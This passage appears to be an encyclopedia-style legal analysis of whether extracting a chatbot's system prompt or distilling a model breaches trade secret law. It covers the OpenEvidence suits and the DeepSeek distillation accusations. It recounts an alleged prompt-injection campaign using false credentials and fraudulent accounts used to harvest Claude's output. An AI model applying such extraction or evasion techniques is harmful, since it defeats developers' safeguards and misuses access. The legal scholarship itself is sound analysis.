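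In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that AI companies can enforce their terms even as contracts, a question Hrdy leaves open. They found that companies had suspended some accounts for violations, but that no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction. OpenEvidence's suit, filed in 2025, includes a claim for breach of its terms.

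Henderson and Lemley's main objection comes from copyright law. A copyright licence permits what would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. But copyright probably does not protect a model's output, because no human wrote it, and may not protect the weights, which are arguably functional. An AI company may therefore have nothing to license. It could still treat its terms as an ordinary contract, but federal copyright law sometimes preempts contract claims that would give a company something like copyright in material that anyone may copy. Henderson and Lemley stress that the answer depends on the court and the restriction, and they expect bans on competing models to fare worse than bans on harmful uses such as disinformation.

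Not all courts have moved in that direction. In *Reddit v. Anthropic*, a federal court in California held that copyright law did not preempt contract and tort claims by Reddit, a discussion site, over the use of its users' posts to train AI. According to Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted*, the court thought Reddit's claim for interference with contracts defended its users' privacy rights, which are different from the right to control copying. OpenAI could not easily make that argument for its clause against competing models, which protects its own market position.

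Henderson and Lemley's argument would also help A and B against a trade secret claim. If A's promise is unenforceable, OpenAI can hardly rely on its breach to show that A used improper means. But even if a court enforced the terms against A, it could still agree with Hrdy that neither A nor B misappropriated anything.

### Competitors, researchers and governments

If breaking OpenAI's terms were misappropriation, studying ChatGPT could threaten a competitor's business instead of being an ordinary risk. A competitor that hires an engineer or buys a dataset may not know whether someone broke the terms to produce what it is getting, but if it had reason to know, it could lose the right to sell its own model. A developer could then use a standard clause to block the kind of copying that normally only a patent can prevent.

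According to Rutgers Law, Hrdy also sees consequences for governments that want to understand how AI systems work. *Trade Secrets and Artificial Intelligence* (Hrdy, 2025), an encyclopedia entry, lists the conflict between trade secrecy and transparency among the main issues in the field. The DTSA does not prohibit government agencies' otherwise lawful activities, and it protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to an official.

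Independent researchers are more exposed, because someone who probes a chatbot for bias, works out part of its hidden instructions and publishes them may not be reporting a violation to anybody. Henderson and Lemley say restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, and the prospect of a misappropriation suit would presumably discourage it more. Hrdy's argument would protect researchers from that suit if a court accepted that they had reverse engineered the model, although OpenAI could still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Regulators would also benefit from the researchers' findings, but they would still need a law requiring developers to disclose anything that outsiders cannot work out from a model's answers, such as the full contents of its training data.

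## The argument applied to OpenEvidence and DeepSeek, and its reception

Hrdy expected *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* to put these questions before a judge. OpenEvidence, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a chatbot that uses current research to answer medical questions. Members of the public can ask it two questions a week for free. Licensed health professionals can ask as many as they like once they verify their licence number and accept the terms of use.

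On February 26, 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal, and its co-founder and chief medical officer, Louis Mullie. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Mullie opened an account with the identification number of a medical professional in Pensacola, Florida, and then tried dozens of times to get the chatbot to disclose its system prompt, hiding some of these attempts inside ordinary medical questions. In this technique, called prompt injection, the user disguises an instruction as a normal request so that the model will disregard its restrictions.

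Hrdy discussed four of OpenEvidence's claims against Pathway: misappropriation under the DTSA, breach of contract, unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and circumvention of technical protections under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. OpenEvidence also brought a fifth claim, for unfair competition under Massachusetts law. It admitted that it did not know how much Pathway had obtained.

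### Why Hrdy thought the claim looked strong

Hrdy wrote that the trade secret claim would initially look very strong to the court. This is consistent with her defense of reverse engineering, which protects people who get access to a product honestly. Signing up with somebody else's medical credentials is a clear example of misrepresentation, which is an improper means under the DTSA.

Because she thought the terms created no duty of confidentiality, Hrdy expected the case to depend on whether Pathway had used improper means. She identified three facts that might count against Pathway: the false credentials, the prompt injection and the breach of the terms. Only the breach depends on the theory that her article attacks. If Pathway had instead hired a licensed physician who registered truthfully and typed the same requests, OpenEvidence would have to argue that the requests were improper in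 themselves or that breaking the terms made them improper.

Hrdy left open whether courts would treat clever prompting like buying a product and taking it apart, or more like hacking a computer or photographing an unfinished plant from the air. One person quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* called the practice a widespread form of AI reverse engineering. Another, Grimmelmann, said developers have found it extremely hard to train a model that reliably follows its restrictions.

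OpenEvidence drew the line between a chatbot's answers and its instructions. Its complaint accepts benchmarking, in which a company tests a rival's model through its ordinary answers, and compares this to a soda maker tasting a competitor's drink. Prompt injection, by contrast, is like sneaking onto the competitor's premises for the recipe. The comparison assumes what OpenEvidence had to prove, since Mullie typed his requests into the same box as every other user. It would also be an awkward precedent for a developer that wanted to sue over distillation, which works from ordinary answers. (The developer could reply that benchmarking only measures a model, while distillation uses its answers to build another.)

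### Pathway's defence

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a much smaller incident. According to Pathway, Mullie had no American identification number because he was a licensed physician in Canada, and he registered under his own name and email address. It argued that the core allegations rested on one 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot repeatedly answered that the question was outside its scope. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering had posed as a physician to open a Pathway account.

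Pathway also pointed out that Mullie could have typed the same requests into the public version without any account. But at that version's limit of two questions a week, 24 attempts would take 12 weeks. If the false number saved Mullie that time, it removed one of the obstacles that protected the prompt.

Pathway made two arguments against the trade secret claim. The first was that OpenEvidence had not identified its secret, because it described the system prompt in metaphors such as "blueprint" and "brain" without showing the text to the court, even under seal. The second was that Mullie had acquired nothing, and the statutory definition of misappropriation does not cover a failed attempt. The second argument is strong against a claim for damages but weaker against a request for an injunction, because the DTSA lets courts prevent threatened as well as actual misappropriation, and OpenEvidence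 had alleged both.

OpenEvidence needed to show that Mullie had succeeded in extracting the prompt, but slowly, and it could give details only of attempts. If Mullie had extracted it in 15 minutes, Pathway could have argued that the prompt was readily ascertainable and therefore not a secret. If the chatbot refused every request, the prompt looks well guarded, but then nobody took it.

On the contract claim, Pathway Medical argued that the terms did not bind anyone, since unregistered visitors never had to click to accept them. That argument is weaker for Mullie, who had an account, than for an anonymous visitor. Its answer to the copyright claim was more persuasive. In a 2024 recommendation, the US Copyright Office had concluded that researchers who use adversarial prompts do not circumvent access controls, because a system receives those prompts like any others. The finding concerns a different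 statute, but a court could use the same reasoning to decide whether a prompt is more like a question or a break-in.

Pathway did not defend the prompts as lawful reverse engineering in its response to the trade secret claim. The judge could therefore have granted the motion without addressing Hrdy's argument.

### How the litigation ended

The judge never had to decide, because OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit on October 23, 2025. It did so without prejudice, meaning that it could sue again. Doximity, an American telehealth company, had announced in August that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity in June over similar conduct, along with a third company, Veracity-Health. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) explains that OpenEvidence intended to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, which was more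 efficient. Gershenson and Pope observe that the Pathway case raised the key issues and left them unanswered.

The Doximity suit was similar. Troutman Pepper Locke describes allegations that a competitor posed as a medical professional and used prompt injection to seek the system prompt. OpenEvidence's lead counsel, Stephen Broome, denied that the case needed new law, saying in *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* that it is well established that trade secret law protects underlying computer code. That is true of source code, but a system prompt is not as hard to extract, even if it is called code.

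Doximity asked the court to dismiss the suit in September 2025, accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition. By November, two rivals were accusing OpenEvidence of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. OpenEvidence and Doximity then settled, as Hughes reported on October 20, 2026, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. The litigation appears to have produced no ruling on whether prompting a chatbot for its instructions is reverse engineering.

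### DeepSeek and the distillation disputes

Distillation raises the legal question on a much larger scale, because the distiller wants a model's abilities rather than one hidden text. In January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have "inappropriately" used its models' output. Hrdy later wrote that at least partial reverse engineering of such models now seemed clearly possible, as her student Devin Owens had insisted when the experts doubted it.

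The accusations became more detailed in 2026. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets litigator at Beck Reed Riden, summarises them:

- In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and used software to harvest its models' output.
- Anthropic named DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at its reasoning, coding and ability to carry out tasks.
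- In April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models.

Anthropic's figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily produce that many, so an AI developer might not notice such a campaign from any single account. But Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and its figures don't measure how much the resulting models learned.

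Elon Musk also testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a dispute over OpenAI's charitable status, that his American company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Anthropic, too, accepts distillation as a legitimate technique, which developers routinely apply to their own models.

Tishler illustrates the financial incentive by comparing the reported cost of GPT-5, more than $2 billion, with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1. The comparison is misleading because the first figure is for developing a model, while the second is only for the extra computing used in training. R1 also came out months before GPT-5, so DeepSeek could not have distilled it from GPT-5. Distillation can still save a competitor a great deal of money, but these figures do not show how much.

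### Whether distillation is like taking a product apart

Tishler doubts that distillation is comparable to reverse engineering, though she accepts that the two look alike on the surface because a competitor pays for access, studies how the model behaves and builds a rival. Traditional reverse engineering starts from a finished good that the seller has handed over, whereas a distiller tries to obtain the reasoning processes and learned representations inside a model, which the developer has kept on its own servers. She thinks this looks more like "extracting something the owner specifically chose not to release".

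The developer's choice cannot make the difference by itself. The maker of the espresso machine also chose not to release its valve design, and competitors are still free to work it out. Reverse engineering would be pointless if it covered only what the seller had already disclosed. Tishler's point about possession is stronger. The buyer owns the machine and may do as they like with it, while a ChatGPT customer has only permission to send requests, and OpenAI can limit that permission.

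Hrdy considers copying a model through its outputs to be, as a factual matter, reverse engineering. Her article's argument therefore implies that distillation would not be misappropriation merely because the terms of service restrict it. But she leaves open whether courts will see a hosted chatbot as something sold on the open market.

Tishler thinks a court could easily apply *Compulife*, the case about insurance quotes, to distillation, because distillers also use software to collect more than any person could. Whether or not that is right, developers have a simpler argument in many of the disputes. If DeepSeek or Moonshot opened thousands of accounts under false identities, they used misrepresentation to get access, as Mullie allegedly did, and Hrdy's argument would not obviously protect them. Her argument would matter far more to a company that distilled ChatGPT through a paid account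 in its own name. Given Musk's admission, xAI might be such a company, if it used ordinary accounts.

Even then, a developer would have to prove what the competitor did with the answers. Tishler imagines a defendant that says, much as Musk did, that it used another company's model only to validate its own. Validation and distillation both involve sending many structured queries and saving the responses, so the developer's logs would look similar in either case. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the defendant's training system.

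Tishler also considers a startup that builds a product on a free, downloadable model and later learns that the model's maker distilled it in breach of another company's terms. The startup could be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the model contained a misappropriated secret. It is in the position of company B in the earlier example, though it may be several steps removed from the distiller, and there could be thousands of startups like it. Under Hrdy's approach, a breach of the terms alone would not expose any of them to a trade secret claim. But if the distiller used false identities, the startups would have to argue that they didn't know or have reason to know about the misappropriation, which becomes harder with each new public accusation.

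### What courts and Congress have done about distillation

In June 2026, Tishler told The New York Times that it was not clear whether distillation was illegal. According to the article, as excerpted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, some scholars think distillation violates the DTSA, but courts have not explicitly decided. No court appears to have done so since.

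The best-known trade secret cases between AI companies concern departing employees. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching staff to get its secrets, and a federal judge in California dismissed that suit for the second time on June 15, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Beck Reed Riden adds that she required active conduct for a company to acquire a secret, so receiving what a job candidate volunteers is not enough. That rule would give little help to someone distilling a model, because sending millions of queries is active conduct. Apple's July suit against OpenAI also relies on a conventional theory of theft, alleging that former employees took files and parts.

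Tishler doubts that American law would have much effect on Chinese developers, because much of the conduct happens abroad. The DTSA can apply to foreign conduct if an act that furthers it takes place in the United States, as the Seventh Circuit confirmed in *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024). Queries to American servers might satisfy that test, but damages would still be hard to collect from a company with no American assets.

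Congress has been considering other remedies. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) and called for sanctions on Chinese laboratories involved in distillation. A separate, more modest bill, described by Johnson in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology produce guidance on countering foreign distillation. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the executive branch had by October neither adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation nor responded to the distillation allegations by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. Anthropic had meanwhile changed its service to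 make Claude's reasoning harder to extract, partly by stopping users from editing conversation history.

Pressure for legislation is growing. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the spread of distillation in China could undercut American restrictions on chip exports. In a joint report with the Select Committee on China, published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes Chinese developers as using "stolen intelligence" and recommends imposing costs on illicit extraction. Calling the material stolen does not settle whether it was a trade secret or whether the developers used improper means. Congress could avoid both questions by penalising foreign distillation directly and leaving the DTSA's general protection for reverse engineering unchanged.

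### Reception among lawyers and scholars

No full review of Hrdy's article or direct criticism of its argument seems to have appeared. Tishler's analysis comes closest to a rebuttal, but she doesn't discuss the article. She cites Hrdy's companion essay, "Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI", published in the *Chicago-Kent Law Review* in 2025, only for the uncontroversial point that model weights and training methods can be trade secrets. The motion Pathway Medical filed in its defence, about three months after the article's issue date, lists no legal scholarship among its authorities.

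Hrdy has presented the article in talks and answered some of her audiences' questions on Written Description. One person asked whether someone who uses ChatGPT to find another company's trade secrets could be liable for misappropriation. She thought so, depending on whether the method was improper and whether the information was still secret once an AI system could find it.

Another asked whether OpenAI could claim a user's secret as its own after the user typed it into ChatGPT. Hrdy said it should not be able to, because the DTSA defines an owner as someone with rightful title or a licence. But the user might never discover what had happened, and would find it very hard to sue. OpenAI promises confidentiality to business customers on enterprise contracts but not to ordinary users. If Hrdy is right about mass-market terms, then neither OpenAI nor an ordinary user owes the other a duty of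 secrecy.

Hrdy's later empirical work suggests that defendants in these cases may also face what she calls an "anti-AI bias." In a study with Joseph Avery of Miami and Mike Schuster of Georgia, she found that judges and jurors are more likely to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI to get the information. If the effect carries over to real trials, a competitor that used software to question ChatGPT could fare worse than one whose engineers typed the same questions by hand. It would then matter a great deal whether the judge told the jury that reverse engineering is a proper means or left the jury to decide what seemed improper.
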